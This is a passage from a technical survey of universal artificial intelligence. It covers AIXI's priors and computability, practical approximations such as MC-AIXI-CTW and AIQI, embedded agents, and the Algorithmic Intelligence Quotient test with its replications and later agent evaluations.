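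A second reply is that training can correct a bad prior. Hutter had already said that AIXI starts with essentially no knowledge of the world and needs a teacher in a kind of childhood, or it would run out of battery. On LessWrong, one participant proposes a learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and forces it to try other actions. This would work in the example above, because as soon as the agent departs from $\pi$ and receives any reward greater than 0, it has observed something $\nu$ ruled out, and the probability of $\nu$ falls to zero.

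Training would not fix every bad prior. Another participant imagines a prior that favors a world just like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No safe training exercise can rule out that world. The dogmatic prior has a similar variant, in which the environment punishes departures only after training ends, so everything the agent sees during training is consistent with it. Training therefore helps only if the prior is already reasonably good.

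Agents can also explore without an operator. Leike studies Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. Under the dogmatic prior above, about one pick in a hundred would come from the original mixture and could lead the agent away from $\pi$. He proves that the strategy's expected value converges to the optimum in every environment of the class, for any prior that gives each of them positive weight.

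To be sure of finding the best policy, the agent has to try everything, including actions with irreversible bad effects. Once it is in a trap where every action is equally bad, it counts as optimal. The guarantee also does not cover any finite period. An agent with the guarantee is better than AIXI in one respect, but the guarantee does not fix the measure, because an agent either has the property or lacks it, and two agents that both have it may perform very differently for a million years.

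Leike and Hutter suggest that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI, a phrase Hutter had used before the negative results. This is reasonable as long as everyone uses the same reference machine. AIXI then has the highest possible score, and every other agent falls short of it by a definite amount that nobody can calculate. On another machine, a different policy sets the standard. On the dogmatic machine built for "do nothing", the standard is a policy that does nothing until it has almost no reward left to lose.

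## AIXI and the programs that approximate it

Running AIXI poses two problems. Its beliefs depend on every program that fits the agent's history, which makes them uncomputable. Its search covers every possible future up to the end of the agent's life, which is intractable even for an agent that already has the right beliefs. Working approximations consider far fewer hypotheses and sample only a few futures.

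### How far AIXI is from computable

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable on every reference machine. Suppose some program computes AIXI's actions. Then an environment can run a copy of this program, give no reward while the agent's actions match the copy's, and give the maximum reward forever once they differ. This environment is computable, so the universal mixture gives it some weight $w$ above zero. AIXI's actions always match the copy's, so it gets no reward, and as it learns to predict the environment, its expected reward falls below $w$. But its observations never contradict this environment, so the expected reward for a different action is still at least $w$. AIXI should therefore take a different action, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

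A limit computable AIXI would be the next best thing, but there are two obstacles, the first of which is ties. If going left and going right are both worth exactly 0.5, a program whose estimates converge to these values may alternate between ranking left higher and ranking right higher, so its recommendation may keep switching forever. This problem disappears if any action within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best is acceptable. The program can then keep its current recommendation until another action leads by more than $\varepsilon/2$. Since both estimates converge, the switching eventually stops.

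The second obstacle arises when the agent has an infinite future. Some programs in the mixture stop producing output, which is treated as the environment ending. Hutter's original definition counts only the rewards in histories that continue forever. Leike and Hutter illustrate the odd result with an environment that offers two actions. One gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a reward of 0.01, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent following the original definition chooses the 0.01. The definition is also hard to compute, because finding out whether a program will keep producing output forever is even harder than finding out whether it halts. Leike and Hutter's alternative counts every reward the agent receives, whether or not the environment ends later.

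The table gives the results for each version. "One level above" means that a program could approach the answer only with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program halts.

| Version of AIXI | Exactly the best action | Any action within $\varepsilon$ of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | At most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |
| Infinite future, only endless histories count | Not limit computable on some machines; at most two levels above | Not limit computable on some machines; at most one level above |
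| Infinite future, all rewards count | At most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |

The usual statement that AIXI is not limit computable therefore refers to the original definition with an infinite future. Leike and Hutter's bounds do not settle whether the exact versions in the other two rows are limit computable.

An agent that accepts nearly optimal actions loses very little reward. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ can shrink toward zero over time at any computable rate, so the loss eventually vanishes. With this tolerance, there is a program whose recommendation for any history eventually settles on a nearly optimal action. But an agent has to act at some point, and if the program is stopped after an hour, its current recommendation is not guaranteed to be nearly optimal. The tolerance also applies to expected reward under the agent's own prior, so an agent with a dogmatic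 prior can be within $\varepsilon$ of optimal and still do nothing for its whole lifetime.

Learning causes more of the difficulty than planning does. If the agent knows its environment, and the environment is computable and never ends, a program can compute a nearly optimal action and halt, though this may take far too long.

### AIXI*tl* and its price

Hutter's own computable version is AIXI*tl*, which limits programs to $l$ bits in length and $t$ steps of running time per cycle. According to *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009), AIXI*tl* runs all programs within these limits in every cycle. Each program outputs an action, and AIXI*tl* takes the action of the program with the highest provable lower bound on its expected reward. Without the proof, a program could be selected just for outputting an enormous reward estimate.

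There are about $2^l$ programs to run, so each cycle takes on the order of $2^l \times t$ steps. For $l = 100$, that means about $10^{30}$ programs. If each runs for only 1,000 steps, a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second needs about 40 million years to choose one action. A 100-bit program is very short, about the length of twelve characters of text, and each bit added to $l$ doubles the time.

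AIXI*tl* is therefore computable but intractable, like the speed priors. Veness and colleagues note that brute-force search of this kind is feasible only in tiny domains, such as repeated games in which two players have two moves each. AIXI*tl* may not even approach AIXI as the limits grow, because that depends on which lower bounds its proof system can establish. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* identifies a large class of utility functions whose expected value a program can approach from below, which helps to prove convergence if the proof system is strong enough.

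### Learning with prediction trees

Veness and colleagues built the first approximation of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer. The program, MC-AIXI-CTW, uses Monte Carlo search to plan and context-tree weighting to learn.

The agent considers only prediction suffix trees instead of all programs. Such a tree predicts the next bit of the history from the most recent bits. In one of the paper's examples, the prediction depends only on the last bit if that bit is 1, and on the last two bits if it is 0. After the string 1110, which ends in 10, the tree gives a probability of 0.3 that the next bit is 1.

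The probabilities come from counting. If a case has so far led to $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the estimated probability of another one is

$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}$$

This is 0.5 at the start and 0.7 after three ones and a single zero.

Larger trees get less weight, as complex programs do in AIXI. A tree's description has a 1 for every point where the tree branches and a 0 for every point where it stops, leaving out those at the maximum depth. If the maximum depth is 3, the example tree has the description 10100. This description is five bits long, so the tree's weight is $2^{-5}$, or 1/32. The description's length replaces Kolmogorov complexity, and a program can compute it by counting these points.

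There are still far too many trees to handle separately. With a maximum depth of 5 there are 458,330, and with a maximum depth of 32, which the agent used in two of its tests, the number of trees has about 760 million digits. Context-tree weighting averages over all of them exactly, without listing them. It uses one full tree and stores at each point $n$ a single number, the probability that the trees starting there give to the bits seen so far:

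$$P_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KT}_n + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

$\mathrm{KT}_n$ is the counting rule's probability if the tree stops at $n$. The product covers all the trees that branch at $n$, and $P_{n0}$ and $P_{n1}$ are the numbers for the two branches. At the maximum depth only the counting rule remains. A new bit changes the numbers only along one path from the root, so with a depth of 32 the agent updates 33 numbers.

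With a maximum depth of 1 there are only two trees. The first keeps a single count of ones and zeros, and the second keeps separate counts for bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1. Suppose the agent sees a 0 and then 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The first tree counts four ones and four zeros in the last eight bits, and assigns them a probability of about 0.00107. In the second tree's counts, every bit after a 0 is a 1 and every bit after a 1 is a 0, so it assigns the same eight bits a probability of about 0.0748, 70 times as much. The two trees started with equal weight, so the second now has 70/71 of the total. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to the next bit being 1, while the first assigns 0.5, and the weighted average is about 0.894.

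Veness and colleagues made two changes to this method so that it could model an environment. The agent's actions enter the history as bits, but the trees do not predict them, since the agent chooses them. Each bit of the observation and reward also has its own tree, which keeps the first bit of a reward, for example, separate from the last bit of an observation.

### Planning by sampling

An exact search would examine every sequence of actions, observations and rewards. In the largest test, a version of Pacman with four actions and $2^{16}$ possible observations, there are about $5 \times 10^{21}$ sequences four moves long, even ignoring rewards. MC-AIXI-CTW instead simulates a few hundred or a few thousand futures and builds a search tree from them.

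Each simulation starts from the present and moves down the search tree. Where it reaches a choice between actions, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(a)}{m(\beta - \alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T(a)}}$$

Here $\hat V(a)$ is the average reward that earlier simulations collected after action $a$. Dividing it by the planning horizon $m$ times the range of possible rewards, $\beta - \alpha$, rescales it to a range of length 1. $T$ is the number of visits to this point, $T(a)$ is the number of those visits in which the agent tried $a$, and $C$ controls how much the agent favors actions it has rarely tried. Suppose that $C = 1$ and that one action has a scaled average of 0.6 after 90 trials, while another has 0.5 after 10. The formula gives about 0.83 for the first and 1.18 for the second, so the next simulation tries the second.

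After each imagined action, the program randomly draws an observation and reward from the learned trees' predictions. When a simulation goes beyond the existing search tree, the program adds a new node there and continues with random actions up to the planning horizon. It then updates the averages along the simulated path. As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge to the values that an exact search with the same model would find.

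In theory, such an agent needs no separate rule for exploration, because a long enough plan includes the benefit of learning something new. MC-AIXI-CTW looked only 2 to 12 cycles ahead in the tests, too few for most of this benefit to appear. Veness and colleagues therefore made it act at random some of the time, and less often as it gained experience.

### The scores

The table lists the eight smaller tests, with the experience and thinking time that the agent needed to perform nearly optimally. It also gives the average reward per cycle, measured over 5,000 cycles without random exploration. The tests ran on an eight-core workstation.

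| Test | Task | Cycles of experience | Seconds per action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | Find the right one of four cells that look the same | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | Find cheese in a maze where some places look alike | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | Listen for a tiger, then open the other door | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | The same, but sit to listen and stand to open | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
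| 4×4 grid | Reach a corner without seeing one's position | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | Play three-card poker against an equilibrium strategy | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The agent received no rules for any of these games, and it did at least as well as two earlier general learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every comparison Veness and colleagues made. In tic-tac-toe a win earns a reward of 2, so even a player who won every game in three moves would average only 0.67 per move. In Kuhn poker the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18 (about 0.056). The agent needed five million cycles to learn Kuhn poker, even though the game has only three cards and two actions.

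To find out how much the planner contributed, Veness and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one that tries each first action and then continues at random. The scores hardly changed in most tests, except in extended tiger, where the average fell from 3.97 to −0.97 because the agent has to sit, listen, stand up and open a door in the right order. They suspect that an accurate model mattered more than deep planning in most of their tests.

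Pacman was much harder, with about $10^{60}$ underlying states. The agent saw only nearby walls and any food or ghosts in its line of sight, plus a rough signal of food close by. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. It was still improving with more experience and search when the tests ended.

### How much of the guarantee survives

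In any computable environment $\mu$, the total squared error of the predictions made by AIXI's universal mixture is at most $K(\mu) \ln 2$, even over an unlimited lifetime. If the shortest program for the environment is 1,000 bits long, the total error is therefore at most about 693.

MC-AIXI-CTW has a similar guarantee, but only if the next observation and reward depend on a fixed number of recent cycles, in a way that never changes, and the trees are deep enough to cover those cycles. The total error over $n$ cycles is then at most on the order of $\log n$, so the average error per cycle still goes to zero.

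This excludes some very simple environments. One example is a light that flashes in cycles 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. A short program describes the pattern, so AIXI's prior gives it substantial weight. Around cycle 10,000, the flashes are about 200 cycles apart. For most of each gap, the last 24 cycles are all dark, so a tree that covers only those cycles, as in the 4×4 grid test, can't predict when the next flash is due. In Pacman, each cycle takes 26 bits and the trees covered about 96 bits, so the agent's predictions used fewer than four cycles of history.

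Good predictions are also not enough for good actions. Veness and colleagues argue that their agent's long-run average reward approaches the best possible if every mistake is also reversible. They admit the argument is not completely rigorous. The argument also assumes enough simulations and a long enough horizon, but the agent in the tests used a short horizon and random exploration.

Another account of the same work, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), says that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". The design does preserve it, since the same program can play any game that someone encodes in bits, but the hypotheses the program considers are much less general than AIXI's. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound. They suggest richer trees that test arbitrary features of the history instead of recent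 bits, but someone would then have to choose the features.

### From planning to prediction

AIXI's formula alternates between averages over what the environment may do and maxima over what the agent may do. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps only the first maximum. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes it as an agent that learns models of both itself and the environment. To evaluate an action, it predicts what it would probably do afterwards and how much reward would follow. It then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. This slightly improves its behavior, and its later predictions take the improvement into account, so later choices build on it.

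Self-AIXI does not need to search over future plans, but it is as theoretical as AIXI because it still uses a mixture over environments. Kim and Lee say that the original proof of its optimality made unjustified assumptions. Their repair makes the agent act at random with a small probability. The agent then almost surely ends up within a small margin of the best value still achievable, and the margin depends on how often it acts at random. They cite a theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that rules out such a guarantee, for any margin below 1/4, for every agent that never acts at random, including AIXI.

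Their own agent, AIQI, also drops the model of the environment and directly predicts how much reward will follow each action over the next $H$ cycles. The agent learns the true total only after those cycles have passed, so it cannot add a total to its history in every cycle. It therefore uses several predictors, each of which adds totals only at regular intervals, so that the latest total is always complete when that predictor makes its next prediction. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI comes as close to optimal as one likes. It is the first agent without a model of its environment for which this has been proved.

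The proof requires a grain of truth, which means that the agent's hypotheses must include the correct one. Here the correct hypothesis describes the rewards that follow from the agent's own behavior, which in turn depends on the agent's hypotheses. Kim and Lee satisfy the condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. It answers at random where any definite answer would lead to a contradiction.

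AIQI also has a weakness that AIXI lacks when it learns from someone else's behavior. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for pressing the first button ten times in a row, 0.3 for starting with another button, and nothing for starting correctly but then making a mistake. The person AIQI watches finishes the sequence only 15% of the time after starting it. AIQI then learns that starting with the first button is worth 0.15 and chooses another button. An agent with a model of the task could work out that it should press the first button every time.

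Kim and Lee also implemented a version called AIQI-CTW, which uses context-tree weighting to predict total rewards. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs of each. AIQI-CTW earned more reward for the same computing time in all three, because it does not simulate futures before each action. However, they stopped MC-AIXI-CTW after 10,000 cycles and in the grid gave it only 40 simulations per action, while Veness and colleagues had used 500. They note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with far more computation. The theorem does not cover AIQI-CTW, since its predictors use shorter intervals than the proof requires.

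### Networks trained on random programs

Another approach is to train a neural network to imitate Solomonoff's prior, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated random programs for a universal machine, ran them, and trained networks to predict the next symbol of the output. To do this well on average, a network has to identify which kinds of program could have produced the symbols so far and give more weight to the likelier ones. With unlimited training and a large enough network, its predictions would approach those of a mixture over the programs that generated the data.

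Most of the computation then happens once, during training, and each later prediction takes little compute. But whoever generates the training data has to stop each program after a limited number of steps, so the target is a computable substitute for Solomonoff's prior. Networks learn even this substitute imperfectly, and no theorem limits their error on a particular string. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that data generated this way helped networks learn general prediction strategies. These networks have been built and run, but they only predict, so an agent would also need a way of choosing actions.

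### Agents that include themselves in the world

AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so its hypotheses do not include a world that contains another AIXI. It also treats its own decisions as separate from the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google and other institutions, changes both. Each of its agents considers hypotheses about whole universes, and each hypothesis predicts the agent's own actions as well as its observations. The agent's actions can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

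The difference matters in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so an agent defects if it treats the other's choice as independent of its own. Now suppose an embedded agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the other player, a near copy, will make the same choice it does. The expected value of cooperating is $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$, and that of defecting is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.4$. The embedded agent therefore cooperates, and with these payoffs it would do so at any probability above 5/7.

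This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news. Causal decision theory considers only an action's effects, so it still recommends defecting, since neither player's choice affects the other's. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential approach is rational for agents that are part of the world they predict. A prior that favors simple universes supports the assumption that the players are similar, because two copies of a 1,000-bit program take little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while two unrelated programs of that length take about 2,000.

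The results are theorems about ideal agents. If the agents' hypotheses contain a grain of truth, their behavior converges to a near-best response to their own beliefs, including their beliefs about how similar the other agents are. Those beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if an agent acted differently. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy the grain-of-truth condition for a class that includes all computable universes, again using reflective oracles.

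Leike constructed such an oracle that is limit computable, like a nearly optimal AIXI, and used it to prove that agents based on Thompson sampling converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any unknown computable environment they share. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain much by changing only its own policy.

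## The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient test

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduced the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), a test that approximates an agent's universal intelligence score, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW and its relatives approximate the ideal agent. The test puts an agent into thousands of randomly generated environments and averages its rewards. (The agent AIQI is unrelated to the test despite its similar name.) The code is public and runs on an ordinary computer.

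### Drawing environments at random

Legg and Veness give simpler environments more weight without computing any Kolmogorov complexities. They generate a program by drawing random symbols until an end symbol comes up, and then run the program as an environment. As with the coin tosses behind the universal prior, each extra symbol makes a program less likely, so a plain average over the sample already favors simple environments:

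$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the $i$-th program drawn, and $\hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$ is the reward that agent $\pi$ actually collected in it.

The programs are in BF, a tiny language by Urban Müller with eight instructions. Legg and Veness added a ninth, for chance events.

| Symbol | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` and `<` | Move one cell right or left on the work tape |
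| `+` and `-` | Add 1 to the current cell, or subtract 1 |
| `,` | Read the next input symbol into the current cell |
| `.` | Write the current cell to the output |
| `[` and `]` | Repeat the instructions in between while the current cell is not zero |
| `%` | Put a random symbol into the current cell |
| `#` | End of program |

Sampling in this way counts every program that produces a given environment, whereas the original formula counts only the shortest, though the shortest still has the most weight. It also avoids the search needed to compute complexity values. For the C-test, an earlier test that needs these values, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs. With sampling, however, we know only the length of one program that produces the environment, not the environment's actual complexity.

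### A few rounds in one environment

In the default version, every cell holds a number from 0 to 4, and adding 1 to 4 gives 0. The input tape contains the agent's latest and earlier actions. The program runs once per cycle. The first symbol it writes is the reward and the next is the observation. For the reward, the symbols 0 to 4 correspond to −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100.

If the newest action comes first on the input tape, the program `,+.,.#` reads that action, adds 1 and writes the result as the reward. It then reads the previous action and writes it as the observation. If blank input counts as 0, an agent that plays 0, 4, 3 and 3 gets the following rewards and observations.

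| Round | Action | Observation | Reward | Reward in the reversed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −50 | +50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | −100 | +100 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | +100 | −100 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | +100 | −100 |

The last column is included because the test runs each program twice, the second time with all rewards reversed. The best action is 3 in the normal run and 4 in the reversed run. An agent that learns from its rewards can find both and earn close to +100 in each run. An agent that always plays 3 earns +100 in the normal run and −100 in the reversed run, so it averages 0.

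The same cancellation happens for any agent whose actions do not depend on its rewards. Legg and Veness wanted a random agent to score zero, which gives the scale a natural baseline. But a chess program that plays to win regardless of reward would also score zero, even if the sample contained chess. Deep Blue's chess adds a little to its score on the universal intelligence measure, whereas AIQ counts only what an agent learns from rewards during the test.

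### What the test changes

Legg and Veness discard every program that takes more than 1,000 steps in any cycle, since some programs never halt. They also end the cycle as soon as a program tries to write more output than it needs, which stops many endless loops. About 90% of programs then stay within the limit. They also discard programs that lack either a read or a write instruction, and the sampler deletes pairs such as `+-` that cancel each other.

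The original definition also admits only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, but nobody can check this for an arbitrary program. AIQ instead allows any reward between −100 and +100 in every cycle and stops after a fixed number of cycles. Legg and Veness considered shrinking later rewards but decided against it because that would give the least weight to the later cycles, when an agent has learned the most.

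With these limits in place, AIQ is an estimate of a computable quantity. If the agent is a program, one could in principle run it in all environment programs up to some length, ignore the longer ones because their combined probability is tiny, and compute the average to any precision. Sampling approximates this average faster. It also provides error bars in both directions, so it can establish that one agent outscores another, which approximation from below cannot do. However, the error bars cover only sampling error, and the distance between an agent's AIQ and its universal intelligence remains unknown.

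### Reducing the noise

Sampling error shrinks slowly as more programs are sampled. If an agent's results in single programs have a standard deviation of 50, the average over 10,000 programs has a 95% margin of error of about ±1, and halving that margin takes four times as many programs. Running the test on several processor cores made it about ten times as fast, and Legg and Veness also added statistical techniques.

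Stratified sampling was the most effective way to reduce noise, making the test roughly four times as efficient. It sorts programs into groups by length and by certain patterns of symbols, then draws more from the groups where results vary most. Suppose short programs make up 40% of the distribution and have a standard deviation of 10, while long ones make up 60% and have a standard deviation of 50. The best split is proportional to each group's share times its standard deviation, or $0.4 \times 10$ to $0.6 \times 50$, so about 88% of the runs should go to long programs. The final average still weights the groups at 40% and 60%, which keeps it unbiased. Running each program with both normal and reversed rewards also reduced the noise, but usually by a factor of less than 1.5.

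The test compares two versions of an agent on the same programs, so that neither gets an easier sample. If each score has a standard error of 0.5 and the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.32. With separate samples it would be 0.71, and reducing it to 0.32 would take five times as many programs.

### The original results

Legg and Veness tested six agents. Random acts at random. Freq tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations. Q(0) keeps a table of the future reward it expects from each action after each observation, and Q(λ) also passes rewards back to the steps that led up to them. HLQ(λ) is a version of Q(λ) that sets its own learning rate. MC-AIXI is the program MC-AIXI-CTW. Each agent except MC-AIXI, which was too slow, ran on 10,000 sampled programs per test. Legg and Veness reported the best settings they found.

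With 100,000 cycles per program, the agents ranked in the order just given, with Random at zero and MC-AIXI at the top, as Legg and Veness expected. With fewer cycles all the scores fell, but MC-AIXI's fell the most and it lost its lead. It seems to learn its model of the world slowly, and Legg and Veness failed in their attempts to adapt it for shorter runs. So which agent ranks as more intelligent depends on the number of cycles, which the experimenter chooses.

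Part of the expected order was close to guaranteed. Q(0) is Q(λ) with λ set to zero, so a well-tuned Q(λ) can fall below Q(0) only through sampling error or because the tuning never tried λ = 0. Freq has to learn only a little to beat Random. The prediction for MC-AIXI's rank was riskier, and it held only in long runs. Legg and Veness had also helped design the two highest-scoring agents, so they predicted the order with inside knowledge of both.

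Legg and Veness also varied MC-AIXI's power, this time with 50,000 cycles. Simulating more futures per action consistently raised the score. Letting the agent use more of its history seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8 bits. With five possible symbols, each symbol takes three bits, so the action, observation and reward in a single cycle take at least nine bits, more than a depth of 8 covers. Either most of the sampled environments require very little memory, or 50,000 cycles were too few for the agent to benefit from more. Legg and Veness raise the second possibility.

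### What random BF programs look like

Legg and Veness generated 200,000 valid programs to see which environments dominate the score. Nearly 40% had at most 10 symbols, but a substantial share had 20 or more. When they evaluated HLQ(λ), the stratified sampler reduced the share of runs on programs of up to 10 symbols to about 20% and increased the share on programs of 20 to 40 symbols.

An environment of 100 bits can already be hard for people to understand, which is relevant to Alexander's objection that environments of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score. With ten equally likely symbols, 100 bits is about 30 symbols. Legg and Veness found programs of fewer than five symbols uninteresting, but by 30 symbols many environments looked incomprehensible to them.

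An incomprehensible environment may still be a useless test. Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, gives this 44-symbol example:

`+[[[+>]<<.,<%->]%,>-<],+[+>.,.%]+>.%%....<+#`

The program contains four write instructions in a row near the end, but only two outputs count. The cycle is over by the third write at the latest, so the last few instructions never run. Vadinský lists several kinds of program from which an experimenter learns little or nothing, including those whose reward is pure chance and those that overwrite the agent's action with a random symbol. For example, `,%.,.#` reads the action and immediately replaces it, so every agent averages zero.

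Programs that do not distinguish between agents pull all scores towards zero and use up computing time. They also make the scale hard to read, because no agent can reach 100 and the highest achievable score is unknown. Vadinský later wrote a better sampler, described in his dissertation, *An Analysis of the Presumptions of Intelligent Behaviour of Computer Systems*. The sampler removes pointless code more thoroughly and greatly reduces the share of these programs.

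### The replication

Legg and Veness published few details of their experiments, so Vadinský repeated them with newly generated programs. The table shows how much his best score for each agent differed from the original, with confidence intervals. A negative number means his score was lower.

| Agent | 1,000 cycles | 10,000 cycles | 100,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
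| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | +3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The four simple agents' scores matched the original results well. At 100,000 cycles they were all about one point lower, which could mean that the new programs were slightly harder. MC-AIXI scored higher than in the original test in short runs and lower in long ones, though the order of the agents' best scores stayed the same. Nobody could explain the discrepancy because the original settings were unknown.

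Vadinský then tried 840 combinations of settings for MC-AIXI at 100,000 cycles. One group of settings averaged 26.8 with plans of a single cycle, a constant rate of exploration and 16 or 32 bits of history. The best group averaged 51.9 with longer plans, exploration that declined over time and only 8 bits of history. This 25-point gap between versions of the same program is far larger than the sampling error. An AIQ score therefore describes an algorithm together with its settings, and more time spent on tuning produces a higher score.

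*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018), the published version of the replication, concludes that the test is reliable overall. It also reports that the differences between agents are small, perhaps because the environments are not complex enough.

### Changing the reference machine

The theoretical objection to the universal intelligence measure is that a suitable reference machine can rank almost any agent highest. Legg and Veness hoped that a simple and natural machine would give sensible results, and they tested this by modifying theirs. They used 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5, gave the observation more cells, swapped the positions of reward and observation, and raised the limit on computing steps. Learning took longer with more symbols, but they reported no qualitative change in the results. The higher step limit had no measurable effect.

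Vadinský's replication confirmed that extra observation cells make little difference to any agent except MC-AIXI. But as the number of symbols rose from 2 to 20, every agent except Freq scored lower, especially MC-AIXI, and the order of the agents changed. This contradicts the original finding. Vadinský used the same settings throughout and suspects that he had tuned the agents too closely to the five-symbol machine. If so, the reordering would partly reflect tuning, but anyone who runs an untuned agent on a single version of the machine faces the same problem.

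Neither set of experiments tests anything close to the machines that Hibbard or Leike and Hutter constructed, because all the variants are still BF, with the same instructions and tape. Legg and Veness describe how different languages would favor different skills. A Lisp-like machine would produce many environments built on lists, and a Prolog-like machine would produce many with logical rules. They also consider a machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. In BF, such a world would need so long a program that a random sample would almost never contain one. They concede that BF provides only one data point, though they find some hope in the fact that it was the first machine they tried. Comparing the same agents on two unrelated languages would give much better evidence, and they suggest the C-test's machine, with input and output instructions added, as a candidate.

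Vadinský reports in his dissertation that a minimum program length makes the test harder and its results less dependent on the reference machine. Hibbard had proposed a minimum for similar reasons. A minimum would exclude Hibbard's one-bit chess program, but someone could still rig the test by choosing a machine that runs chess for every program starting with 1. Chess would then keep half the weight at any length. A minimum length therefore helps against accidental bias in the reference machine, which is the more realistic concern for a practical test.

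### Later agents

Most of the later AIQ scores come from Vadinský and his students in Prague. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) tested vanilla policy gradient (VPG) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), two agents that use neural networks and adjust the probabilities of their actions directly. With enough training, both reached about the same maximum score as Q-learning, the family that includes Q(0) and Q(λ). In short runs they did much worse, and PPO learned faster than VPG.

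Some of the difference may come from software faults. The documentation for xvado00's *AIQ-POA*, the code for both agents, warns of numerical errors, which probably occur in environments where changing the policy barely affects the reward. The errors become more frequent as the agent takes fewer steps between updates. At 10 steps they noticeably reduce the score, and PPO has more of them than VPG.

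Deep Q-learning replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network, which lets it handle far more situations than a table could list. Dvořák tested two versions in his master's thesis, *Vyhodnocení agentů hlubokého Q-učení pomocí testu algoritmického IQ* (2024). Both placed near the top when he compared the best configurations of all agents, but neither differed significantly from plain Q-learning. Vadinský and Dvorák followed with a conference paper, *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (2025).

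The methods tie because five possible actions and five possible observations require a table of only 25 entries, so a network offers no advantage. But deep Q-learning became famous for learning many Atari games from the screen, where there are far too many possible images for a table. An experimenter with only the default AIQ scores would have had no reason to expect that difference.

Other students tested variations on Q-learning. SARSA learns from the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning assumes the best one. Kurek, in *Evaluation of agent SARSA in the algorithmic IQ test*, found that SARSA scored below Q-learning, as he had expected, but was surprised that the extended version, SARSA(λ), scored slightly below plain SARSA. Marek, in *Implementace agenta Dyna-Q do testu algoritmického IQ*, tested an agent that adds planning to Q-learning. It did better with less planning,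 the opposite of the result for MC-AIXI, though he warns that his limited evaluation may be wrong.

The largest of these experiments, reported in Dlouhý's *Explorative analysis of the effects of hyperparameters on Q-learning*, covered 945 configurations of a single algorithm, Q-learning, each with 10,000 environments and 100,000 interactions. Fast learning and frequent exploration gave a quick start, but slower learning and less exploration gave higher scores later. Some settings were harmful only in combination. For example, planning very far ahead lowered the score sharply unless the agent limited how far back it passed rewards.

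### Whether the score predicts anything

Legg and Veness conclude that AIQ "behaved sensibly" because the agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher. They admit that no experiment can show a test of intelligence to be correct, but they did establish that the formula can be turned into working software. This was enough for Vadinský to call AIQ the most suitable practical candidate, despite its known limits, in *Přehled přístupů k vyhodnocování inteligence umělých systémů* (2018), a survey of ways to evaluate artificial systems. Another of his reasons is that AIQ checks for success in simple tasks, whereas the Turing test takes success in a complex one as sufficient.

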